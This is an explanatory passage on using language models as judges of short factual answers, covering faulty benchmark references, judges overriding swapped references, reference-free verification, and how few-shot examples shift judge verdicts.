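The estimate of 3% could be too low, because an error would stay hidden if all three people relied on the same mistaken web page and so gave the same answer. *SimpleQA Verified* compared sources and found more problems. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, it had 1,218 questions left. It then removed 101 because the question was ambiguous or the sources supported different answers, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% apart. Together these were 12% of the 1,218 questions.

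The two percentages measure slightly different things, since a conflict between sources does not always mean that the reference is wrong. The authors had also favored questions that three leading models all got wrong. A faulty reference is one reason every model might fail, so selecting a test's hardest questions this way also tends to select faulty ones.

Expert-level tests have much larger problems. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, examined all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, its reference answer and the accompanying explanation. Several models also tried to answer the question, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the items that seemed fixable. The results, published in February 2026, were:

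| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 |
| Revised | 1,143 |
| Still uncertain | 689 |

Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation, which the judge is never given. When the reference answer itself needed correction, it was usually wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted. Wrong answers made up about 70% of the reference faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

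One question describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and asks where the damage is. The original reference answer was the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. The experts changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve originates. Before the change, a judge that followed its instructions would have rejected the correct answer, "midbrain".

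Zhai and colleagues ran models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only questions with a change to the question or the reference answer:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
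| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. These gains are consistent if about a quarter of the text-only questions had a faulty question or reference answer, and most of the other models' gains imply a similar share.

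Some of the gain comes from rewriting unclear questions, which the models could then answer, rather than from correcting references that had led the judge to reject right answers. The revision may also favor the models somewhat. The researchers used models' answers to flag suspicious items and suggest repairs, so they were more likely to catch a wrong reference if models disagreed with it than if models made the same mistake. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models included in the tests.

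Faulty references also distort measures of calibration. If a model correctly answers "midbrain" with 95% confidence but the reference is wrong, the answer is counted as a confident mistake. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision.

Testers can separate the two kinds of false rejection by checking a sample of rejected answers, first against the reference answer and then against independent sources. If an answer matches the reference, the judge made a mistake, perhaps by overriding the reference. If an answer is true but doesn't match the reference, the test needs fixing. Questions on which several strong models give the same answer, but not the reference answer, are a good place to start, although the models may all have learned the same error.

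## What if the judge's own knowledge contradicts the reference, or there is no reference?

A judge that is told only to match answers should accept "Cleveland" as Ohio's largest city if that is the reference answer, even if it learned in training that the largest city is Columbus. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones to test whether judges do this. Most of its 13 judges often failed, even when the candidate and reference answers were the same.

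### How the swapped-reference test works

The researchers took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and another 452 from FreshQA, which records how quickly each answer is likely to change. Each question had its original reference answer and a wrong one, the swapped reference. Language models wrote a full-sentence candidate answer to match each reference, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

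The researchers made the swaps in two main ways. A random swap uses an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the set. For example, the number of University of California campuses changes from 10 to 126. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5, such as Jens Lehmann instead of Gianluigi Buffon as the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if all 13 judges labeled it incorrect when asked directly.

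The judges used SimpleQA's original prompt, which is verdict-only. Each question gives four pairings of reference and candidate. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is the tiger Shere Khan, and the random swap is Bing Russell, an American actor. The percentages show how often each judge gave the right verdict for that kind of pairing on NQ-Open with random swaps:

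| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B, thinking version | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | yes | 94.5% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | no | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | no | 91.7% | 88.7% | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | yes | 26.8% | 50.6% | 98.2% | 98.7% |

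In the last pairing, GPT-4o gave the wrong verdict almost three quarters of the time and Qwen3-30B about half the time, even though the candidate answer repeats the reference.

The study summarizes the four results as an accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

Each accuracy is the average of two pairings. GPT-4o averages 96.5% in the first two rows and 59.2% in the last two, so its gap is 37.3 percentage points. The gap is 28.9 points for Qwen3-30B, 7.2 for its thinking version and 2.8 for GPT-5. (The rounded figures above imply about 7.9 for the thinking version, but the study's main table gives 7.2.)

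The gap alone doesn't show which mistake a judge makes. Four simple rules would give these verdicts when the reference is wrong:

| Rule for saying yes | Candidate: Shere Khan | Candidate: Bing Russell | Accuracy with swapped references |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate matches the reference | no | yes | 100% |
| The candidate is true | yes | no | 0% |
| It matches and is true | no | no | 50% |
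| It matches or is true | yes | yes | 50% |

GPT-4o mostly behaves as if a candidate has to match both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen3 4B, a small thinking model, often behaves as if matching either is enough. On SciQ with random swaps, it correctly accepted 92.7% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference, but correctly rejected only 24.0% of those that gave the original answer. The version without thinking correctly accepted only 18.3% and correctly rejected 91.2%. The gaps are similar, at 40.0 points with thinking and 44.3 without, but the thinking version is too lenient and the other is too strict.

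The size of the gap also depends on the questions. The table gives the gap in percentage points for random swaps:

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
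| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The gaps are largest on SciQ, whose facts are stable and well known, and smallest on PopQA. The researchers suggest that swapping one name for another is less noticeable because a "who" question still makes sense afterward.

### Is the judge's own knowledge the cause?

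To test whether the judges were simply bad at following the prompt, the researchers asked each judge the questions and found those on which its answer differed from the original reference. They then used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. For example, GPT-4o gave "secularism" as the word for separation of church and state, where the original reference was "separationism". With these swaps, the gap on NQ-Open nearly vanished, so the judges could follow the prompt when the swapped reference matched their own answer.

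However, this result does not fully fit the idea that judges favor their own answers. In this experiment, the original reference contradicts the judge, so a judge that favored its own answer should have been less accurate with the original references than with the swapped ones. Instead, the two accuracies were about the same. Perhaps the judges had little confidence in their own answers, or recognized the original answer as correct once it was given.

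Two other comparisons suggest that the gap comes from the judge's knowledge. The researchers swapped in either very famous or very obscure people, chosen by Wikipedia page views, and every judge had a larger gap with the famous ones. A judge probably knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to be sure that he did not play the Elephant Man, but may know nothing about an obscure person named as someone's father. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, probably because models are less sure of the latter and so more willing to accept the reference.

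The gap is also larger when the reference looks more absurd. On NQ-Open, Llama 3.3 70B has a gap of 33.4 points with random swaps but only 3.5 with plausible ones, although it had marked every plausible swap as wrong. GPT-4o's gap falls from 37.3 to 13.0. The researchers attribute this to random swaps conflicting more strongly with what the judge knows. But a judge might also treat "Bing Russell" as a data error, as a person might, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

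### Do reasoning, examples or firmer instructions help?

The researchers tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. One told the judge to go only by the reference answer and not to use outside knowledge. Another added few-shot examples with swapped references, including one that accepts "Joyce John II" as the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup because the reference says so. A third asked for up to five bullet points of reasoning before the verdict, and the fourth took a majority vote over several such outputs. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points under each prompt:

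| Questions | Swap | Standard prompt | Firmer instructions | Few-shot examples | Reasoning, then verdict | Reasoning and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ | random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA | random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA | random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open | plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
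| SciQ | plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA | plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA | plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Firmer instructions are the only change that narrows the gap in every row, but more than half of the gap remains. The BrowseComp prompt has a similar instruction not to argue for any answer other than the reference, but the study did not test that prompt.

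The examples barely help, which is surprising because they show the judge exactly what to do. They narrow the gap slightly in three of the four sets with random swaps and widen it in all four with plausible swaps. The result may not reflect the examples alone, because the version of this prompt printed in the study also ends with a reminder to write reasoning before the verdict.

With plausible swaps, reasoning narrows the gap on every set. With random swaps, it narrows the gap on PopQA but widens it on the other three sets, most of all on SciQ, where the gap rises from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The study's statement that reasoning makes random swaps worse is true of only three of the four sets. Voting changes little, as one would expect if the judge makes the same mistake in most of its runs.

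To see why reasoning can hurt, the researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases with random swaps. They chose cases that GPT-4o judged correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it. In all 50, GPT-4o used its own knowledge to override the reference. In one case, the reference and the candidate answer were both "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error, and that the answer should be Shere Khan, so it gave the verdict "incorrect". Because the researchers selected only cases in which reasoning had failed, the explanations show how this failure happens but not how often.

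The prompt's wording matters too. GPT-4o's gap is larger with the ambiguous 2023 prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues ("Is candidate correct?") than with the standard prompt in seven of the eight rows, and it reaches 74.3 points on SciQ with random swaps. Some of this gap may come from the prompt's ambiguity.

### Does a more capable judge follow the reference better?

The study concludes, mainly from comparing models of different sizes, that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. Among models without thinking, a larger model is often no better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap is 23.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 30.4 for the 32B version and 24.2 for the 72B version. The gap is also larger for Qwen3-30B than for Qwen3-4B, although that comparison is weak because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

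Among thinking models the pattern is reversed. On SciQ, the gap is 40.0 points for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, 13.8 for that of Qwen3-30B, and 2.3 for GPT-5. If capacity includes the ability to reason at length, the study's results contradict its conclusion. A fairer summary is that extra size did not reliably help models without thinking, but the strongest thinking models nearly closed the gap.

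Built-in reasoning helped a lot, even though prompted reasoning often made GPT-4o worse. One possible explanation is that a thinking model has more room to detect the conflict and then return to its instructions, whereas GPT-4o had at most five bullet points. The study did not test this, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are a closer comparison. The thinking version correctly accepted far more candidates that matched the swapped reference, but it also wrongly accepted the original answer somewhat more often.

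### When should a judge override the reference?

Few real tests would list Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, so the large gaps with random swaps are weak evidence of how often judges fail in ordinary use. The researchers reply that they needed artificial conflicts to isolate the problem, and that a judge told to compare an answer with a reference should do so however odd the reference looks. This is a fair defense of the experiment as a test of whether judges follow instructions, and it also applies directly to tests that use counterfactual answers on purpose. The plausible swaps are a better guide to how often judges make errors on an ordinary test.

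A conflict is most damaging when the reference is right and the judge is out of date. For example, if a country elected a new president after the judge's training ended, and both the reference and the candidate answer give the new name, a judge that relies on its training will reject a correct answer that matches the reference. The small gaps for quickly changing facts on FreshQA suggest that judges follow the reference more often in such cases, though the swapped answers there were false rather than newly true.

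If the reference is wrong, as Cleveland is, a judge that overrides it gives credit to a true answer, which may be what the user wants, but many judges seldom do this. With plausible swaps on NQ-Open, GPT-4o rejected the original, true answer 96.6% of the time and GPT-5 97.0%. Qwen2.5-72B overrode the reference more often but still rejected 73.4% of true answers. A tester therefore can't rely on the judge to correct faulty references.

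Judges sometimes override a reference even when nobody has deliberately swapped it for another. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which apparently meant who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answer said that the boy and girl are unnamed characters, and the judge ignored the reference and accepted the answer. The researchers found the answer hard to fault because it was true under the more obvious reading of the question.

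Overriding the reference causes a problem even when the judge is right, because the score then mixes answers that match the reference with answers that the judge believes are correct. A tester could instead have the judge base its verdict on the reference alone and report any reference it suspects is wrong in a separate field. People could then check the flagged questions and correct the references for every model at once.

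### What can a judge check without a reference answer?

Without a reference, the judge has to decide whether the answer is true. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compares this to asking a student to grade an exam without an answer key, and tests whether a judge can grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself.

Six models wrote 1,200 responses to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts labeled each response, and the researchers dropped the 13% that got no clear decision. The judges wrote reasoning before their verdicts and took a majority vote of five. The responses were long, and any error made a response wrong, so the results don't give error rates for short answers such as names and dates.

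The researchers divided the questions according to whether the judge had answered them correctly. They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Its own answer as the reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
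| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had themselves answered wrong. Giving a judge its own answer as the reference hardly helped, because that answer was wrong. A human-written reference sharply raised the judges' agreement with people. With human-written references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

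An overall average can hide this weakness. If a judge can answer 90% of the questions, poor verdicts on the other 10% barely change its average agreement. But those are the hardest questions and the most useful for comparing strong models. The judges also accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models, especially when they had no reference or used their own answer as one.

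A reference has to be correct to help. For one question, about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), the correct answer is 3, but the original reference, written by GPT-4, gives 0 because of a sign error. Krumdick and colleagues found that a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none, because it led judges to reject right responses. A completely unrelated reference did not have this effect. This fits the swapped-reference results, in which judges mostly followed believable errors and often ignored absurd ones. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges sometimes identified a reference as wrong and overruled it to reach the right verdict, but when judges accepted a response despite a wrong reference, most cases were simple reasoning errors.

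References written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed they were correct. Testers can therefore let a model draft the references, as long as people check them.

These judges date from 2024, but newer work also finds that a better judge doesn't make up for missing evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges check claims with and without the source documents. The best judge without the documents was 58.7% accurate, averaged over good and faulty claims, while the worst judge with them reached 77.5%. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. In the same study, a reference answer helped on questions with a single answer.

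### Recognizing a fact that the model cannot recall

A judge may still recognize an answer that it could not have produced, just as a person who can't recall who won a prize may know the name on seeing it. Davidson and colleagues studied how this happens in language models by training eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to produce the invented ones but kept more of the ability to verify them.

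The researchers then looked for the same difference in GPT 5.4, using real scores from basketball games. For games from around 2013, the model gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it rejected 20% of the right ones and accepted 12% of the wrong ones. These would be its false rejection and false acceptance rates as a reference-free judge of those games.

These averages include the half of the games whose scores the judge could produce. Even if it judged those perfectly, it must have accepted at least 60% of the right scores for the other half, since (100% + 60%) / 2 = 80%. By the same calculation, it must have rejected at least 76% of the wrong ones. That is better than guessing, so the judge could check some facts that it couldn't recall. Krumdick and colleagues found much less of this ability, perhaps because the answer to a finance problem has to be worked out and can't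 just be recognized.

Recognition is still unreliable. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and GPT 5.4 judges each claim separately. If the two verdicts are independent, the possible results are:

| Verdict on Alice's score | Verdict on Bob's score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% |
| no | yes | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |
| yes | yes | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
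| no | no | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% |

In more than a quarter of such disputes, the judge would accept both claims or neither.

Facts that change cause another problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to a question, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted both as correct. The training text, like much real text, contained the new answer but no statement that the old one was false. A reference-free judge could therefore accept both Cleveland and Columbus. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with the weekly Billboard song chart. They were more likely to reject another top-ten song than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

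Greater reasoning effort did not fix these errors. Overall verification accuracy stayed about the same, but OpenAI's models became more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, while Gemini 3 models became less biased toward acceptance. Smaller versions of both model families were worse at verifying facts, and the smallest GPT 5.4 model still gave verdicts on facts it declined to answer questions about. A small judge model may therefore give a firm yes or no about facts it barely knows.

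### Letting the judge search or decline

A verdict based on a guess looks the same as one based on knowledge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore has the judge search the web when its first verdict is too uncertain, and give no verdict if the uncertainty remains. *SAGE* (2025) also gives a judge web search, but has it search repeatedly rather than only when its first verdict is too uncertain.

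The method measures uncertainty from the probabilities of the possible verdicts, so a p(yes) near 0.5 counts as very uncertain. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the method accepts the verdict. Otherwise it gives the judge the top three web results for the question and asks again. It accepts the second verdict only if the uncertainty is below a second threshold, and otherwise leaves the answer for a person to judge.

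To set the two thresholds, the tester chooses a maximum error rate for accepted verdicts and tries the judge on answers whose labels are known. The error rate in that sample could be low by luck, so the tester compares an upper estimate of it with the maximum. If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the upper estimate at 95% confidence is about 16%, which would meet a maximum of 20% but not one of 15%. Of the threshold pairs that meet the maximum, the tester picks the one that accepts the most verdicts.

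Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on 2,000 questions from each of four sets. The table shows the share of answers that received an accepted verdict at an error limit of 20%, with the judge's own knowledge only before the slash and with search after it:

| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 59% / 100% | 7% / 82% | 3% / 100% | 5% / 74% |
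| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | 87% / 100% | 14% / 81% | 15% / 100% | 35% / 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 70B | 84% / 100% | 12% / 51% | 15% / 77% | 24% / 53% |

Using only its own knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter model could assess most answers to TriviaQA questions but few answers to NQ-Open or PopQA questions. Search helped greatly, though less when a stronger model had written the answers. Search also made the judge less certain about 14% to 29% of the answers. Another language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with the reference, so the measured error rates include that model's mistakes.

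An error limit of 20% is loose for a factual test. At a limit of 5%, no judge gave an accepted verdict on more than 21% of the answers in any set, even with search.

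## What do examples in the prompt change?

A rule such as "an incomplete answer is incorrect" still leaves the judge to decide which answers are incomplete. Few-shot examples help by showing labelled answers, but they can also shift verdicts in ways the tester did not intend. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found that a small judge accepted far more wrong answers when three of its four examples had the label "yes".

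### How SimpleQA's examples separate three labels

The original SimpleQA prompt starts with examples and gives its rules afterward. It lists 13 candidate answers to a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children, and labels three correct, six incorrect and four not attempted. A short list of reasons follows each group, and further notes give examples about numbers, missing surnames and typos.

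Four of the 13 answers form two close pairs:

| Candidate answer, in summary | Label |
|---|---|
| Malia | Incorrect |
| There are two children. One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| I don't know the names, but there are three children | Incorrect |
| I can't answer without searching the web, but there are two children | Not attempted |

The example labels "Malia" incorrect, presumably because the bare name implies that there is only one child. The reply omits a name but contradicts nothing, so it also seems to fit Wei and colleagues' definition of "not attempted". The second reply states that a name is missing, so it implies nothing false. A judge with only the definitions could reasonably give both replies the same label. The other pair shows that a false detail makes a reply incorrect even if the reply declines to answer.

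Another test could label some of these examples differently. The prompt marks a reply incorrect if it offers three pairs of names, one of them right, without choosing one. The later version printed in *KoSimpleQA* includes SimpleQA Verified's changes and gives a nearly identical reply as an example of "not attempted".

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with only two of the grades. They did not test the prompt without its examples, so their check doesn't show how much the examples helped.

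### Examples that include reasoning

SimpleQA's prompt asks for a single letter and no other text, so its examples need only an answer and a label. In a reasoning-then-verdict prompt, each example should also contain the reasoning, because language models tend to continue in the format they have been shown. If every example goes straight from the candidate answer to the verdict, the judge may do the same, even if the instructions ask for an explanation. A complete example might be:

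```
Question: What are the names of Barack Obama's children?
Reference answer: Malia and Sasha
Candidate answer: Malia.
Reasoning: The question asks for all the names. The candidate gives
           one name as if it were the whole answer, but the
           reference answer has two.
Verdict: incorrect
```

The reasoning here states the rule that the judge has to infer from SimpleQA's example. It also shows the judge how long an explanation should be and where to put it.

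The order of the rating and the reason matters in examples too. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to think step by step, but their output format put the rating before the written reason, so the reason could not affect the rating.

### Three kinds of failure in KoSimpleQA

The researchers behind *KoSimpleQA* found that their judge, GPT-4o, was too quick to label wrong answers "not attempted". They identified three kinds of reply that it mislabeled:

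- False refusals. One question asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award. The reply said that there were no clear records, although the winner, the soprano Sumi Jo, is known.
- Irrelevant answers. Asked for a painter's courtesy name, a model named the wrong painter and gave no courtesy name.
- Broken text, such as gibberish in a mixture of languages.

The researchers revised the prompt to make the judge mark all three as incorrect. They then reviewed outputs from one thinking model, HCX SEED 14B Think. The judge's agreement with experts on whether to mark a reply incorrect or not attempted rose from 75.27% to 97.58%.

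This large gain came from written rules as well as examples. The study describes the revision as adding counter-examples for the three failures, but the printed prompt has a matching example only for false refusals: "I don't know their names, and such records are usually hidden." It covers the other two failures with rules.

The study does not report how many replies were reviewed. If both percentages refer to the same replies, there were at least 372, the smallest number that can produce both figures (280 agreements before the revision and 363 after). The study also does not report whether these replies were separate from the ones used to decide on the changes. If they were the same, the result shows that the revision fixed known errors, but not that it would work as well on new replies or on another model's style of refusal.

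The new rules also conflict with an old example. "Not attempted" now applies only to replies that offer no guess, but the reply with three possible pairs of names still has that label. Testers who add a rule should check that the existing examples still follow it.

In *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapted the same prompt for questions where web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Many of these questions involve counting, so the researchers added an example of rejecting a reply that states "8 players" but lists seven or nine. They also removed the examples about numerical precision and typos. The judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with two of the researchers on 98 of 100 answers, but *SEALQA* does not report how the original prompt would have done.

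### Detailed prompts and weaker judges

Thakur and colleagues (2024) compared four prompts that asked only for a verdict on TriviaQA answers, ranging from about 45 to 301 tokens. The two shortest asked whether the answer was correct, given the references. The third added guidelines, and the longest had guidelines with examples. With the longer prompts, agreement with people rose slightly for the three best judges (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B) and fell for the weaker ones. Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker models cannot follow many instructions at once.

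The experiment provides little evidence about few-shot examples, because the longest prompt has no worked cases with a question, reference answer and candidate answer. Its examples are short phrases inside the guidelines, such as the "December" example from the human raters' instructions. The guidelines also differ between the two longer prompts. The longest one limits the judge's output to "correct" or "incorrect", but then allows "maybe correct" and "maybe incorrect" for difficult cases. That contradiction alone could make a weak judge do worse.

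### How many examples are enough?

Most experiments on the number of examples come from other judging tasks. They suggest that a few well-chosen examples provide most of the benefit:

| Work | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AltRA-Test* (2026) | Five datasets, with 0 to 15 random examples | Usually little change after three to five examples |
| *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) | Grading how relevant documents are to a search | More than half the gain from 16 labeled cases came from the first four, one for each grade |
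| *Who judges the judges?* (2026) | Checking compliance with rules, with five examples per criterion | Agreement rose by 5 to 12 percentage points for three small judges and did not rise for a fourth |

There were exceptions. On one dataset in *AltRA-Test*, two Gemini models kept improving as examples were added, up to 15. The fourth judge in *Who judges the judges?*, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, gained 44 points on one criterion and lost 30 on another. That study had only 44 cases, so chance may explain part of these shifts. The gains in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* are for programs that a language model wrote to do the judging, although labeled cases also helped ordinary model judges. The choice of cases mattered more than their number.

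Examples can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot responses in both orders. Adding three examples, one for each possible verdict (first response better, second better, or a tie), raised the share of consistent verdicts from 65.0% to 77.5%, but agreement with people stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 also became more consistent, but its bias shifted from the first response to the second. The share of pairs in which it favored the first response fell from 50.0% to 16.2%, while the share in which it favored the second rose from 1.2% to 28.7%.

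Song and colleagues used many more examples, up to 128 in their main experiments. GPT-4o rated solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from 1 to 10, and its ratings became more repeatable as the researchers added examples with model-written evaluations. Adding examples without evaluations had almost no effect. Those examples lacked both ratings and explanations, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. The researchers measured quality by asking GPT-4o to compare its own evaluations, not by checking them against human labels. If the examples contain GPT-4o's mistakes, adding more examples could make it repeat those mistakes more consistently.

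Examples also make the prompt longer. Zheng and colleagues report that their examples made each call four times as expensive. At the prices assumed earlier, adding 1,000 tokens of examples to a 300-token prompt would raise the cost of a one-word verdict almost fourfold.

### What happens when most examples say yes?

Ahmad and colleagues ran the closest test to ordinary short-answer judging. The tested model answered questions about video clips, but the judge, a small 2024 model called Llama 3.1 8B, saw only text and compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers gave the judge four examples at a time and varied how many were labeled "yes".

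For each of two question sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, two people labeled the same 200 answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The answers stayed the same in every condition, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge's examples. Dividing the reported error counts by the numbers of wrong and right answers gives these rates:

| Labels of the four examples | NExT-QA, false acceptance | NExT-QA, false rejection | MSVD-QA, false acceptance | MSVD-QA, false rejection |
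|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 38% | 27% | 42% | 24% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set A) | 46% | 37% | 48% | 31% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set B) | 38% | 32% | 44% | 21% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 76% | 6% | 71% | 10% |

With three yes examples in the prompt, the judge accepted 86% of NExT-QA answers, while people accepted 56.5%. Three no examples did not lower the judge's acceptance rate by a comparable amount. A tester who looked only at overall agreement with people would have missed the problem, because the judge made 73 errors on NExT-QA with mostly yes examples and between 63 and 82 with the other sets.

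The judge also performed poorly with balanced examples. Its acceptance rate was close to the human rate only because its many false acceptances and false rejections nearly canceled out.

Ahmad and colleagues think that "yes" examples had a larger effect because the judge already leaned toward "yes". This is doubtful because, with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. The researchers could have tested the explanation with the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but they did not record them.

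It is also unclear whether the labels caused the whole effect, because only one set had mostly "yes" examples, and its mix of question types differed from the others. Tests with a single example did show an effect in the same direction, with the judge accepting about 5 percentage points more answers on NExT-QA and about 7 points more on MSVD-QA when the example's label was "yes". But each of these averages covers only two examples per label, and the model being tested also saw the examples, which may have changed its answers.

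When the prompt contains a single example, the score also depends a lot on which example it is. With five different examples, each used alone, the score on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. With four examples in the prompt, it ranged only from 53.6% to 57.9%, excluding the set that was mostly yes.

Older research cited by Ahmad and colleagues had found similar effects in models that classify text. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favored the most common label among its examples. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that reordering the examples could change accuracy by up to 30 points. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order fixed, so their results don't show whether it affects a judge. Thakur and colleagues found that the order of the reference answers could matter. When they shuffled the list, Llama 2 7B changed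 its verdict on "Granite City" as a name for Aberdeen. The larger judges seldom changed their verdicts.

### Choosing examples and testing them

The best source of examples is the judge's own errors. A tester can run the judge on human-labeled answers with no examples in the prompt, then sort its mistakes by type. If the judge often accepts a year when the question asks for a full date, the tester could add one example in which "1937" is marked wrong because the question asks for the day, month and year, and another in which it is marked correct because the question asks only for the year. Together, the examples show the judge that the level of detail required depends on the question.

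Such pairs also make it harder for the judge to rely on a surface feature. If every hedged answer in the examples is incorrect, the judge may learn to reject hedges. SimpleQA's prompt reduces this risk by including hedged answers under all three labels. For example, one answer labeled correct gives both names but adds that the speaker would have to double-check. Length needs similar care, because a judge that sees only short correct answers and long incorrect ones may start to reject long answers.

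The examples should also come from several models. If they all come from one model that always refuses with the same phrase, the judge may learn that phrase and miss refusals that are worded differently.

Testers should keep the examples in the prompt separate from the questions they use to check the judge. If a labeled answer appears in both the prompt and the test, the judge can copy the label, and its measured accuracy will be too high. *KoSimpleQA* avoids this in its false-refusal example by taking the mistake from a test question and recreating it with the question about Obama's children.

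To find out whether the examples help, the tester needs labeled answers that were not used to choose the examples. Splitting the labeled set by question works better than splitting it by answer, because several models often give the same wrong answer to a question, and that answer could otherwise end up in both parts. Suppose the judge makes 20 errors on 300 held-out answers without examples. If adding examples corrects 12 of these but causes 9 new ones, the total falls only to 17. That drop could easily be due to chance, and the new errors may be of a more harmful kind, such as accepting wrong names.

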